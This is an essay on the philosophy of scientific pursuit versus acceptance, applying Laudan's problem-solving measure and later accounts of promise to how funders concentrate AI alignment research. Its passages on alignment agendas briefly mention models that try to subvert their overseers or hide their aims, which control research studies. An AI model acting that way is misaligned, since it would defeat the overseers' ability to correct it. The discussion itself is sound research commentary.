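# Does concentrating alignment research on one approach require evidence that it is correct, or only that it is the most promising?

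## The difference between pursuing an approach and accepting it

AI alignment research is the attempt to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, and above all to keep future, more capable systems from acting against human interests. Researchers follow many approaches, and nobody has yet shown that one of them will work for systems far beyond today's. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the alignment of superintelligent AI as an unsolved problem. Because people, money and computing power are limited, funders and laboratories have to decide how much of each to put behind which approach.

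In 1977 the American philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a scientific theory from pursuing it, which means working on it further. A good reason for one need not be a good reason for the other. If that holds for alignment, the field might have good reason to put most of its effort into an approach that nobody yet has good reason to accept. But the field might not, because moving a whole field is a bigger step than one scientist's choice of project.

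### Many agendas and no paradigm

A research agenda is a connected programme of alignment work with its own problems, methods and explanation of how it would help. Arb Research's yearly survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), describes many such agendas. Iterative alignment adjusts a trained model by optimising its outputs towards what people want. Unlearning is meant to remove chosen knowledge or abilities from a model, such as skill in virology. Control researchers assume that a model may be trying to subvert its overseers, and look for procedures that get useful work out of it anyway. The survey's companion website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), also covers weak-to-strong generalisation, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

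The survey estimates that more than 500 full-time workers are on iterative alignment and 10 to 50 on unlearning, and the website estimates 2 to 20 for weak-to-strong generalisation. These figures are rough, because the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and the largest number includes the post-training teams of most AI companies. Even so, effort is far from evenly spread. Alignment research is already somewhat concentrated, meaning that a large share of the field's people, money or computing power goes to one approach.

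Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, used the word paradigm for a shared achievement that gives a field its model problems and methods. Many alignment researchers call their field preparadigmatic, meaning that it has no paradigm. Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, writes in its note *Pre-paradigmatic* that researchers broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems but lack a generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods.

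Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find less agreement than that. They distinguish three ideals that are all called alignment. Under "task reliability", an aligned system does what we want. Under "social judiciousness", a system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Under "takeover avoidance", it is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, and the main worry is a very capable system that hides its aims. These ideals can conflict. Work that stops models from making things up looks like progress to someone worried about misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object that it makes models more competent without making their aims safer.

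Standards of evidence in alignment are also unsettled. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on a series of essays in which Nora Ammann asks what counts as evidence and how to measure progress. While those questions remain open, two competent people can look at the same results and disagree about whether an agenda is doing well.

Suppose a funder pays 100 alignment researchers, who are spread over several agendas. Agenda A looks better than the rest, but no experiment has shown that its methods will work in much more capable systems. An adviser urges the funder to move 90 of the researchers to A. A colleague objects that nobody knows whether A is correct. The adviser answers that nobody needs to know, because it is enough that A is the best bet. The two may agree on every fact about A and still disagree about what kind of reason the move requires.

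### Pursuit, acceptance and reliance

To pursue an idea is to work on it, by developing, applying or testing it, without being committed to its truth. Fleisher's *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022) lists typical activities: running new experiments, refining the theory, checking its auxiliary assumptions, and defending it against objections. To accept an idea is to treat it as true, or as the best available, because the evidence supports it. An idea is pursuit-worthy, or promising, to the degree that there are good reasons to work on it further.

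Relying on an alignment technique is different from pursuing or accepting it. Someone relies on a technique when they use it in a way that makes safety depend on it working. Reliance should be based on acceptance, but people can rely on a technique without accepting it. For example, a company may release a model with whatever technique it has, even though its own researchers doubt that the technique would work on a stronger model.

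A case from medicine shows how an idea can be worth pursuing without being worth believing. In 1980 doctors agreed, with good reason, that excess acid, often due to stress, caused peptic ulcers (sores in the stomach or the part of the gut just below it). As Fleisher recounts, a great deal of research supported the acid theory, treatments based on it worked reasonably well, and a landmark 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach.

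Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, traces the rival theory to 1979, when Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, happened to notice spiral bacteria in a stomach biopsy. Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him in 1981. Thirty attempts to grow the bacteria failed that year. Over Easter 1982, busy laboratory staff left a culture in the incubator for five days instead of the usual two, and colonies appeared. In October, Marshall got the results of a study of 100 patients. Only people with gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, carried the bacteria, and all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had them. He sent a report to the Australian Gastroenterology Society, which rejected it, though it accepted 59 of the 67 submissions for its meeting.

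Thirteen out of thirteen is striking, but it didn't show whether the bacteria had caused the damage or had settled in tissue that something else had damaged. Marshall himself raised this question in print in 1983. Decades of research also went against his theory, so the society's members had reason not to accept it, whatever one thinks of their refusal to hear about it.

Fleisher argues that Marshall and Warren were nonetheless rational to pursue the bacterial theory by the standards of good inquiry, apart from any gain to their careers. He counts a fact as evidence for a theory if it raises the probability that the theory is true. Being easy to test hardly raises that probability, since most testable theories are false. But it is a strong reason to work on a theory, because investigators will learn something from a test whatever the result. The bacterial theory was very easy to test because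 investigators could look for the organism in ulcer patients, kill it with antibiotics, and see whether the ulcers healed.

Thagard reports that eliminating the infection cured about 90% of duodenal ulcers, whereas acid-reducing drugs had brought relief but no cure. According to The Biomedical Scientist, a professional magazine, a US National Institutes of Health panel concluded on 9 February 1994 that ulcer patients with the infection should receive antimicrobial drugs. This was fifteen years after Warren first saw the bacteria, and for much of that time the theory was worth pursuing but not yet ready to be accepted.

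This argument does not depend on the idea having turned out to be right. The study of 100 patients would still have been worth doing if it had found no link, but hardly anyone would now tell the story. Because such failures are rarely retold, the case cannot show how often a promising idea that goes against the evidence turns out to be right. It shows only that an idea can be promising without there being enough evidence to accept it.

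A result can also be accepted and yet leave little to pursue. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, a short book on this literature, takes an example from the philosopher Thomas Nickles. David Hilbert solved a long-standing problem in the theory of invariants, the branch of algebra that studies expressions whose value stays the same when their variables are transformed. Nobody doubted the result, but on Nickles's account it marked the end of a research programme because it left so little to do. James Watson and Francis Crick also solved a long-standing problem when they found the structure of DNA, but the structure suggested how genetic material copies itself, and a field grew out of that idea.

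A funder who is only deciding where to send researchers would therefore be wrong to wait for proof that an approach works. If someone proved tomorrow that agenda A works, her best choice might be to move most researchers out of A and leave a few to document how to use it. Evidence that A is correct helps determine whether to use it, but affects how many people should work on it only through what it implies about the remaining work.

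### The problem of innovation

If scientists worked only on well-supported theories, nobody would work on a new one, because it has had little testing or development. The new theory would then never gain support, and the established theory would keep its place for lack of a rival. Rachel and Larry Laudan called this the problem of innovation, and asked how it can ever be rational for scientists to take up new theories if the standards for accepting one are demanding. The philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend similarly argued that people who want a guarantee that an idea will perform before they allow work on it are asking for something only that work could supply.

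The rule would be even more restrictive in alignment than in medicine, where it would at least have allowed work on the acid theory. No alignment agenda has been shown to work in systems more capable than today's, so a funder who required that evidence would fund nothing.

In 1938, Hans Reichenbach divided the study of science into a context of discovery, which he left to historians and psychologists, and a context of justification, where philosophers could ask whether a theory deserved belief. On that view, choosing what to work on depends on temperament or luck, not reason. Fischer replies that promise does not fit this division. A theory's promise matters while the theory is still taking shape, but scientists also cite it to justify what they do, and others can judge whether that justification is good.

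Laudan argued that pursuit has standards of its own, and proposed the rate at which an approach has been solving problems. Fischer adds that any standard for pursuit must allow a weaker theory to score higher than a well-supported one, since it has to explain why sensible people leave the second for the first. Lowering the bar for acceptance would not meet this condition. It would permit work on a new theory but could never favour it, because the established theory would still score higher on the same scale.

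So the problem of innovation partly supports the adviser. The colleague cannot object to all work on A merely because A is unproven, since that objection would have stopped every new theory. But the argument shows only that somebody must work on unproven ideas. Five people would be enough for that, so it does not follow that A should have 90 researchers.

### Promising compared with what, and for whom

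Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, offer a formula that helps distinguish the claims. An approach X is worth pursuing for Y, a scientist or a whole community, exactly when work on X is conducive to certain goals Z that Y has. People who call an approach promising usually leave at least one of X, Y and Z unspecified.

The goals matter a good deal in alignment, since Jha and colleagues found that the word covers three different ideals. An agenda that makes models follow instructions more reliably may be the most promising one for task reliability but a doubtful one for takeover avoidance. Two people who disagree about whether an approach is "the most promising" may have different goals in mind.

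The phrase "conducive to" is also ambiguous, since it can mean more conducive than the alternatives or conducive enough. An approach's comparative promise is how it ranks against the others, and its absolute promise is whether it is worth the effort at all, judged against some threshold. If every agenda falls below the threshold, the best one has comparative promise but not absolute promise. A funder who knew this about A might do better to look for a new idea than to assign 90 people to A. There may also be no single most promising agenda. If one agenda is more testable and another explains more, and nobody can say which criterion matters more, neither ranks above the other.

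Šešelja and colleagues also point out that ranking approaches one at a time differs from ranking combinations of them. In a version of their example with the 100 researchers, agenda A needs all 100 to make any progress, while agendas B and C need 50 each. B looks as promising as A, and C looks somewhat less so. Ranked individually, A and B tie for first. But the funder can staff either A alone or both B and C, and B and C together may offer a better chance of success. If so, putting all the researchers into A would be a mistake, even though A is among the most promising agendas.

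Fischer distinguishes how promising an approach looks before the work is done from how promising it looks once the results are known. Only the earlier judgement can guide a decision, so A's failure would not by itself show that backing it was a mistake. An approach's past record helps with the earlier judgement, but an approach that has succeeded so far may have little left to contribute.

An approach may be worth pursuing for a community but not for a particular member of it, because members differ in training, equipment and interests. Fischer, a philosopher, can think climate research is highly worthwhile without having any reason to do it himself. Šešelja and colleagues use this distinction to argue that scientists can all agree that several theories deserve work, and each can then take up one. They are replying to Kuhn, who feared that scientists who all followed one set of rules would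 all choose the same theory, and so thought that disagreement kept science diverse. They also think that a community has an interest in developing back-up theories, because any dominant theory may turn out to be wrong. In a field of 100 alignment researchers, all could believe that agenda A is the most likely to succeed and still be right to want 30 of them to work on other agendas.

### Working on an approach, relying on it, concentrating on it

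The funder's adviser and her colleague are arguing about concentration, but much of what each of them says applies to a different decision. The adviser argues that A is promising and that nobody can prove anything in advance, which is a reason to work on A. If she gives A a handful of researchers and it fails, she loses their time. Marshall and Warren had reasons of this kind, which were good enough for what they were deciding.

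The colleague's worry that A may be incorrect would be decisive if someone proposed to rely on A. Bowkis and colleagues explain why reliance is unusually dangerous in alignment. Nobody can safely test a very advanced AI by putting it where it could do serious harm, so researchers measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge what the results imply. In most sciences later work exposes earlier mistakes, but in alignment an overconfident judgment could lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone has found the error. Evidence that A is the best available option would not be enough to justify that release. The developer would need something closer to a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe to use.

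A funder can concentrate research on A without believing that A is correct, just as a researcher can work on A without believing it. The funder could move 90 researchers to A and still advise every laboratory not to trust the result. But this takes people away from rival approaches, so the funder needs reasons to prefer A to the work those researchers would otherwise have done, and those reasons must hold for the ninetieth researcher as well as the first.

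Concentrating research on A also affects the evidence that will be available later, when someone has to decide whether to rely on A. Bowkis and colleagues warn that findings which share assumptions and methods tend to be wrong together, so a large body of them can look like much stronger evidence than it is. They are writing mainly about research done by AI systems, but they say human research has the same weakness, and a field with 90 of its 100 researchers working on one agenda would produce this kind of evidence. They also say that people make systematic errors when steering research, including when they judge which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. If they are right, the funder has to allow for error in her ranking of A as well as in A itself.

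## Laudan's measure of progress and his rule for choosing what to pursue

A funder needs something to measure in order to rank approaches before the results are in. Larry Laudan offered a measure in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), where he also distinguished pursuing a theory from accepting it. He proposed that scientists judge theories by the problems they solve, not by whether they are true.

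Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, explained this choice to his critics by arguing that it is irrational to adopt a goal if we do not know how to reach it, could not recognise that we had reached it, and could not tell whether we were getting closer. He thought true theories were such a goal, whereas scientists can see which problems a theory has solved. In his view, scientists therefore have good reason to accept a theory when it solves problems better than its rivals, even without proof that it is true.

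Laudan meant the book mainly as a description of how scientists have made such choices. His critics read it as advice on how scientists should choose, and he agreed to defend it as such. A funder who used it to divide money among alignment agendas would be taking it as advice.

### Research traditions and their problems

Laudan mainly scored research traditions, which are families of theories that share methods and assumptions about what the world is made of. Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, gives Einstein's account of the photoelectric effect as an example of a single theory and the theory of evolution as an example of a family. Nobody can test a tradition directly, so Laudan judged it by how well its latest theories solve problems. An alignment agenda is similar in some ways, since it combines assumptions about how AI systems will behave with methods for changing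 that behaviour, and it can outlive the failure of any one technique.

Laudan counted two main types of problem. One is the empirical problem, a question about the world, such as why heavy bodies fall with such regularity. It counts as solved if any theory has solved it and unsolved if none has. It is an anomaly for a particular theory if a rival has solved it but that theory has not. The phases of Venus, for example, were an anomaly for Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy because Copernicus's system could account for them. Scientists usually call any awkward result an anomaly, but on Laudan's definition a result that no theory can explain does not count against any of them.

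A theory has a conceptual problem when it is vague, circular or inconsistent, or when it clashes with something else that people have good reason to believe. According to Koertge (1981), in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, Laudan allowed that a theory could clash with a well-tested scientific theory, a picture of the cosmos, a view about proper scientific method, or even an ethical or political doctrine. In Galileo's time, for instance, the new astronomy conflicted with the old physics. Laudan thought conceptual problems had mattered at least as much as empirical ones in the history of science.

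Laudan also needed a definition of solving a problem that did not depend on truth. In his 1981 reply, a theory solves a problem if the theory and a description of the starting conditions together logically imply a description of the thing to be explained. By this test Ptolemy solved the problem of retrograde motion, the apparent backward drift of the planets, although his theory was false. Laudan thought this fitted how scientists talk, since they still readily say that Ptolemy explained retrograde motion even though his system turned out to be wrong.

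### From problems to a score

Moser sets out Laudan's guidelines for weighting problems by importance. A problem that one theory has solved becomes important for all rival theories. Solving a problem counts for more if it was an anomaly for another theory, if it concerns basic natural processes, or if solving it also solves narrower problems. An anomaly weighs more when the gap between prediction and experiment is large, and more again the longer a theory has failed to resolve it.

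Laudan then combined the weights into one quantity, problem-solving effectiveness:

effectiveness = weight of solved empirical problems − weight of anomalies − weight of conceptual problems

Laudan's formula does not count unsolved problems. When a theory solves one, its score rises and its rivals' scores fall, because the problem becomes an anomaly for them.

Laudan judged a tradition's standing at a given time by the effectiveness of its latest theories, and its rate of progress by how fast that standing changed over some period. He distinguished this rate from general progress, which compares a tradition's oldest theories with its newest. An old tradition can have made a lot of general progress but be progressing slowly now.

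### One rule for accepting and another for pursuing

Laudan holds that scientists should accept the tradition with the highest problem-solving effectiveness, but that it is "always rational to pursue" a tradition with a higher rate of progress than its rivals. These rules can pick different traditions, because a tradition with low effectiveness can still be improving fastest. A scientist may therefore work on a tradition that she has no good reason to accept. She may even alternate between two traditions that contradict each other, which would make no sense if working on a tradition meant accepting it.

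Laudan strictly applied the distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. He held that in the sixteenth century it was more rational to accept the older, Earth-centred astronomy than to accept Copernicus's theory, though it was rational to work on Copernicus's theory. He also held that it was irrational to accept Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1930s. He conceded that separating acceptance from pursuit might look like having his cake and eating it, and said the distinction was designed to allow exactly that.

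Fischer suggests that the rate of progress matters because a field that is developing fast also tends to raise new questions fast, so a newcomer can hope to find some that are easy to answer. If a tradition has made no significant advance for a long time, earlier researchers have probably answered its easy questions already.

### Atoms against affinities

Laudan's own example is John Dalton's atomic theory, published in the early nineteenth century. As Fischer retells it, most chemists then worked with the theory of elective affinities, which held that each element combines more readily with some elements than with others. That theory had gathered support for a century and explained many reactions. Dalton's theory had serious problems, but it predicted that elements combine in fixed proportions by weight and in simple multiples of them. Carbon, for instance, forms two oxides, one with twice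 as much oxygen as the other for the same weight of carbon.

The prediction gave chemists a lot of work to do, because they could use the weights in which elements combine to calculate the relative weights of their atoms. About eight grams of oxygen combine with one gram of hydrogen to make water. If a particle of water contains one atom of each, an oxygen atom must be eight times as heavy as a hydrogen atom. If it contains two hydrogen atoms, as chemists now know it does, the oxygen atom is sixteen times as heavy. Dalton didn't know the formula, so he assumed that compounds are as simple as possible. This gave him the wrong formula for water, but it let chemists start measuring atomic weights.

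Whitt (1990), in *Theory Pursuit*, reports that for most of the nineteenth century many chemists took up the theory without accepting it. Edward Frankland, in a discussion printed in 1868–69, said that he could not "accept it as true" but had used it "as a useful ladder" and would go on doing so. In the 1880s another chemist, Jacobus van 't Hoff, weighed a different theory almost as an investor would. He judged that the kinetic-molecular theory, which explains heat and pressure by the motion of molecules, barely returned the 4% interest rate of the day and so was not worth pursuing.

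These reports are good evidence that working scientists separate pursuit from acceptance. They are weaker evidence for Laudan's rule, since Frankland does not mention how fast atomism was progressing, and a chemist could find a theory useful without comparing its rate of progress with that of its rivals. A record of success also could not have drawn Dalton to the theory initially. According to *Transforming Atomic Chemistry into an Experimental Science*, his atomism grew out of a Newtonian theory of gases, which he had come to through his interest in the weather.

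It is also unclear how much atomism had solved. Needham, a philosopher at Stockholm University, argues that nineteenth-century atomic accounts of fixed proportions explained little, and that atomism did no serious explanatory work in chemistry until the turn of the century. If he is right, the rapid progress in Laudan's example was more in measuring atomic weights than in explaining chemical combination. Laudan can answer that Dalton's theory implied the fixed proportions, which is all he requires of a solution. The rate of progress then depends on what should count as a solution, which is the point in dispute.

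### An invented example

The following numbers are made up, and every problem has the same weight. Tradition A is old and well established. Tradition B is new. (Neither has anything to do with the funder's agenda A in the previous section.)

| | Solved problems | Anomalies | Conceptual problems | Score now | Score three years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition A | 40 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 24 |
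| Tradition B | 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

A's score is 40 − 10 − 5 = 25, and B's is 12 − 3 − 3 = 6. A scientist who follows Laudan will accept A because its score is much higher. But B has gained six points in three years while A has gained one, so she may rationally work on B despite its low score.

Now suppose that 5 researchers have been working on A and 100 on B. A has gained one point, or 0.2 per researcher, and B has gained six, or 0.06 per researcher. By this measure, A has progressed more than three times as fast as B, which reverses the ranking.

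Suppose instead that the two groups had changed places three years ago and that each researcher had achieved as much as before. A hundred people on A would have added 20 points, and five people on B would have added 0.3, so Laudan's rule would have favoured A. In this example the rule favours whichever tradition has more researchers. A funder who moves most of a field onto one approach, whatever her reasons, can therefore expect its score to rise faster than its rivals', and three years later she can cite that progress as proof that she was right.

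Progress per researcher is a better guide than the raw rate, but it is an average, and the funder needs to know how much the next researcher would add. A's five researchers may have taken the only easy problems left, in which case a sixth would achieve much less than they did. Averages over small groups are also unreliable. If A's researchers had solved one fewer problem, A would have gained nothing, and B would have led on both measures.

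Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, point out that a tradition can have a low rate of progress merely because too few people work on it. Their example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which may have been slowed in this way. Physicists worked on it intensively from 1915 until the late 1920s, but between about 1925 and 1955 it stagnated and drifted out of mainstream physics. In the mid-to-late 1950s both the number of researchers and their output revived. Anyone who treated a high rate of progress as necessary for pursuit would have had to give up general relativity during the decades of stagnation.

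Laudan's rule makes the fastest rate of progress a sufficient reason to pursue a tradition, not a necessary one, so it does not forbid work on slower traditions. This answers Duerr and Fischer's objection for a scientist choosing her own project in 1940. It does not help a funder who uses rates of progress to decide where everyone should work, because the slow tradition then loses its people whether or not anyone has called it irrational. The history leaves one doubt about Duerr and Fischer's explanation. People and results returned to general relativity at about the same time, and that timing alone cannot show whether new people produced the results or new results attracted the people.

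### Ideas without a record, and records that do not last

Laudan meant his distinction to explain how scientists can reasonably take up new theories. Fischer objects that Laudan's rule explains this only for scientists who join after work on a theory has begun. A new idea has no record until somebody works on it, so its rate of progress is unknown and the rule gives the first person no reason to start.

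One could again reply that the rule does not forbid her to begin. That defends her against the charge of irrationality but does not explain her choice. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) reads Laudan's account more broadly, so that scientists can be justified in working on a theory with serious problems if it has the resources to solve problems that would otherwise stay unsolved. This reading would cover Dalton, but it replaces a measured rate with a judgement about potential. Ernan McMullin had already discussed potential in 1976, and Laurie Anne Whitt later tried to spell it out. The rule therefore gives the funder no guidance on the youngest alignment agendas, which may include the ones that most need her money.

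Fischer notes that the rule is a guide to the future only if recent trends hold, and whether they will hold is what someone deciding whether to invest wants to know. Since finding the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists have looked for other new particles without a conclusive result. Judged only by this recent rate of progress, nobody should build another multi-billion-dollar collider, but a larger machine would reach energies that physicists have never explored, and results from the old machines do not show what is there.

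A defender of Laudan could say that a tradition's past rate of progress is evidence of its future rate, though not proof, and that the evidence is better when conditions stay the same. This seems right, so a record is less reliable when conditions change. The fruit-picking argument for Laudan's rule describes one such change. If people solve the easiest problems first, a young tradition's early rate will overstate its later rate, and the easy problems will run out sooner as more people join. In alignment, conditions are also due to change because the systems are meant to become more capable. Rapid progress with today's models is evidence about progress with later ones only to the extent that the same methods carry over.

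The choice of period matters too. Suppose that tradition A in the invented example scored 5 ten years ago, and that B scored 0 until three years ago. Over the last three years, A gained a third of a point a year and B gained two points a year. Over the full ten years, A gained two points a year and B gained 0.6. A funder who looks back three years will pick B, and one who looks back ten will pick A. Fischer finds the same ambiguity in particle physics, which looks weak if judged since 2012 and highly successful if judged over the past century. Laudan did not say how long the period should be.

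No single length of time would suit every field, but the funder could choose a period before she looks at the scores, then check whether other periods give the same answer. When they disagree, as they do here, she can't settle the question from the record alone. She would then have to argue about whether A slowed because its problems ran out or because its researchers left.

### Counting problems and weighing them

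All of this assumes that someone can produce the scores, which Koertge doubted. She asked whether a theory solves infinitely many problems, since it has infinitely many consequences. Laudan answered that only observed states of affairs count, and people can have examined only finitely many of those, so the number of solved problems is finite.

That makes counting possible in principle, but Koertge also asked who decides what goes on the list. In Laudan's book, a problem arises when someone thinks that something is so and needs explaining. Koertge wrote that her neighbour believes little green men are riding on his corn-picker and wonders why. He has a problem in this sense, but surely not one that science should get credit for solving. Her more serious example was the chemists who thought that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. They mostly saw no need to explain why things gain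 weight when they burn, so the gain was not a problem for them. Two camps can therefore keep different lists of problems, and each can score well on its own list.

Laudan's guidelines for weighting problems partly answer this. Once one theory has solved a problem, the problem becomes important for its rivals, whether or not their supporters had cared about it. When the oxygen theorists explained the gain in weight, it counted against the phlogiston theory. As for the green men, he insisted that at any given time some methods of inquiry are better supported than others, and that scientists should judge theories by the best methods available, which would rule out a neighbour's fancy.

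Moser, writing ten years later, thought that Laudan was not entitled to such standards. Laudan wanted to explain rational choice in terms of progress, and progress in terms of solved problems. But scientists need standards of rational choice to judge which proposed solutions are adequate, so the explanation is circular. If Laudan drops the standards and relies on logical implication alone, he avoids the circle, but solutions become very easy to produce. Koertge asked whether an almanac solves the problem of when the moon will be full, since it implies the right dates but explains nothing. Moser added that a theorist could keep raising the score with makeshift changes, each made to fit a single awkward result.

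Problems are hard to weigh even when everyone agrees on what they are. *Laudan's Problem Solving Model* (1993), a short note in a philosophy journal, gives a historical case. Antoine Lavoisier's theory of acids had one major conceptual problem, its failure to explain why compounds such as hydrogen chloride are acids. Justus von Liebig's theory had three, yet chemists preferred it between 1840 and 1885. The case counts against simply adding up problems, though it is less damaging to Laudan's measure, in which one heavy problem can outweigh three light ones. But if a problem's weight can be known only after chemists have chosen a theory, the measure fits any choice and cannot guide one.

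Changing the weight of one problem can change which approach Laudan's rule for acceptance selects. In the invented example, A leads B by 25 points to 6. If one of B's twelve solved problems deserves a weight of 21 instead of 1, B's score rises to 26, and the rule switches from A to B. Laudan admitted in 1981 that his theory still lacked clear criteria for telling one problem from another and for weighting them, and he called it a sketch of a model.

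### What the rule would need in alignment

To use Laudan's rule on alignment agendas, researchers would first have to agree on a list of problems, which would be hard because each of the rival ideals that Jha and colleagues distinguish would produce a different list. Pooling the lists would be unfair, because under Laudan's guideline a success on one camp's problem becomes an anomaly for every rival that has not matched it. An agenda aimed only at preventing takeover would then lose points for failing to stop models from making things up, which it never set out to do. The funder could avoid this by choosing one ideal and scoring agendas against it, but the rate of progress would then be relative to her choice.

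Researchers would also need a way to tell a solved problem from one that only appears solved. Laudan's own test is for theories, and it does not carry over well to training methods, which do not imply a description of anything. A training method changes how a model behaves, usually by making some bad behaviour rarer, and Laudan acknowledged that he had no version of his model for statistical results. The natural substitute is to call a problem solved when the method works in tests. That is often reasonable for present systems, but for much more capable systems researchers have only stand-ins to test on, as Bowkis and colleagues explain, and a problem solved on a stand-in may come back in the real system.

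In the invented example, suppose that four of B's twelve solutions fail when researchers try them on a stronger system. If nobody else can solve those problems, B's score falls from 6 to 2, and most of the gain that recommended it disappears. If tradition A's methods do solve them, the four problems also become anomalies for B, and its score falls to 8 − 7 − 3 = −2. The rate of progress that the funder relied on would have been an artefact of the tests.

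The way Laudan's measure treats unsolved problems may be the most serious difficulty in applying it to alignment. Nobody knows how to make sure that a system far more capable than its overseers does what they intend. By Laudan's definitions, that is an unsolved problem rather than an anomaly, so it does not lower any agenda's score. Researchers on every agenda could solve smaller problems for years, and one agenda would always have the highest rate, while the field came no closer to its main goal. Giving the main problem a heavy weight would reward an agenda that solved it, but would not show in the meantime which agenda was getting closer. To judge that, researchers would have to break the problem into steps and agree that completing them leads to a solution, which is part of what they dispute.

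Arb Research roughly estimates that iterative alignment has at least ten times as many workers as unlearning, and perhaps more than fifty times as many. Its score would have to rise faster by the same multiple to match unlearning's progress per researcher. Anyone who cites iterative alignment's faster progress as a reason to enlarge it further has to show a gap of that size.

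## Later accounts of what makes an idea promising

Laudan's rule can't guide a funder when an idea is too new to have a record. Other philosophers have looked for signs of promise that an idea can show from the start, but they disagree about which signs count. Some of their accounts would let the funder rank two alignment agendas, while others would only help her argue about how promising one is.

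### Potential and performance

In 1976, the philosopher of science Ernan McMullin distinguished two kinds of fertility. A theory's proven fertility is its success so far, including how well scientists have used it to deal with anomalies, and McMullin thought this mattered for acceptance. Its untested fertility, or potential, is how likely it is to lead to interesting extensions, solve outstanding problems, connect separate areas or open up new ones. Fischer reports that McMullin thought the two could conflict, because a theory full of untested suggestions has great potential but, for the same reason, little support.

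Copernicus made this kind of judgement about the potential of Ptolemy's astronomy, which most astronomers accepted, before he had fully developed his own system. According to the philosopher Eli Lichtenstein, he thought that further revision was unlikely to make Ptolemy's astronomy both simpler and more accurate, and that he might do better by rethinking its foundations.

A theory can have untested fertility without any record, so McMullin's account covers the first person to work on an idea. But that person needs to know how to recognise potential, and Fischer objects that McMullin never specified what potential consists in or how anyone could track it. Fischer also thinks McMullin separated a theory's past record from its future potential too sharply, since a good record is some guide to potential.

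Laurie Anne Whitt combined Laudan's and McMullin's ideas in 1992. Her historical indices of promise depend on a theory's past record. A theory has conceptual viability if scientists have sharpened its concepts by using them, brought in concepts from other fields, and found that it accounts for many independent phenomena. It has empirical fertility if its solutions have become more accurate or more numerous, or if scientists have extended it to new problems without adding makeshift assumptions.

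Whitt's formal indices of a theory's promise do not depend on its track record. They are features the theory has now that suggest to researchers what to do next, such as a good analogy. Ernest Rutherford compared the hydrogen atom with the Solar System, in which light planets circle a far heavier Sun at distances much greater than their own size. This let him predict that small, light electrons circle a heavy and distant nucleus. Whitt thinks an analogy is powerful when scientists understand the familiar system in detail, have a well-established theory of it, can match its parts exactly to parts of the unfamiliar one, and do not yet know how far the likeness goes. Rutherford's analogy met all four conditions. Once researchers have worked out everything an analogy suggests, it no longer gives them a reason to keep pursuing the theory.

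Weak-to-strong generalisation also rests on an analogy, in which a weak model supervising a stronger one stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can study the models in detail, and they still have a lot to learn about how similar the two cases are. The match is less exact, since a weak model's mistakes may differ in kind from human ones. By Whitt's conditions, the analogy is a good reason to run the experiments but a poorer reason to expect the results to carry over.

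Her other formal index is a theory's experimental strategy, meaning the assumptions and procedures that let scientists test it, such as Dalton's assumption that compounds are as simple as possible. Whitt thinks that a strategy is more promising when scientists can cite more varied evidence for it, and that a powerful new instrument adds to a theory's promise. Fischer points out that she does not explain what makes an instrument powerful. He also finds such indices too abstract to settle which theory to work on. If one agenda has the better analogy and another the better instrument, a funder who follows Whitt has no way to weigh one against the other.

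### Potential coherence and continental drift

Šešelja's *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach* presents an account she developed with Christian Straßer. They start from the philosopher Laurence BonJour's view that coherence is what justifies a set of beliefs. Beliefs cohere when they are consistent, are connected by many inferences, and leave few anomalies. New theories usually do badly by this standard. Galileo's physics was at first less coherent than Aristotle's, and Dalton's atomism less coherent than the theory of affinities.

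Šešelja and Straßer therefore look at potential coherence. They compare a new theory to a painter's sketch, which nobody would expect to match a finished picture. The sketch may still include something that the finished pictures lack, such as a way of showing depth. A new theory gains potential coherence if:

- it explains something that its rivals explain badly or not at all, or explains a standard problem in a new way;
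- a small, unified set of hypotheses does the explaining, and the theory connects with established theories in other fields, especially ones that its rivals have not managed to connect with;
- it is consistent, both internally and with established theories in other fields. Contradicting the established rival does not count against it.

This list covers a theory's strengths. For its weaknesses, they add a fourth criterion, programmatic character, which a theory has if researchers have a framework for carrying on despite its known problems and for working to solve them.

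Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift shows how the criteria work. In the early twentieth century, Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. This explained why fossils on opposite sides of an ocean are alike and the coastlines match. His opponents explained the fossils by land bridges between the continents, but these conflicted with isostasy, the theory that the Earth's crust floats in balance on denser material. Wegener explained both the fossils and the coastlines with a single claim, which also had links to physics and seismology.

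The worst problem for Wegener's theory of continental drift was the mechanism. Nobody knew what force could move a continent, and critics thought that continents could not plough through the hard ocean floor. Wegener estimated from other people's measurements that the ocean crust was at most 5 km thick and the continental blocks about 100 km. A continent would then move mainly through fluid material, with only a thin, semi-rigid layer in its way. Critics also objected that the ploughing should have deformed the sea floor, and he replied that isostasy would stop large elevations from forming. His model fitted what geologists knew in the 1920s, though it may now look completely wrong. It also gave them isostasy and the material under the crust to investigate.

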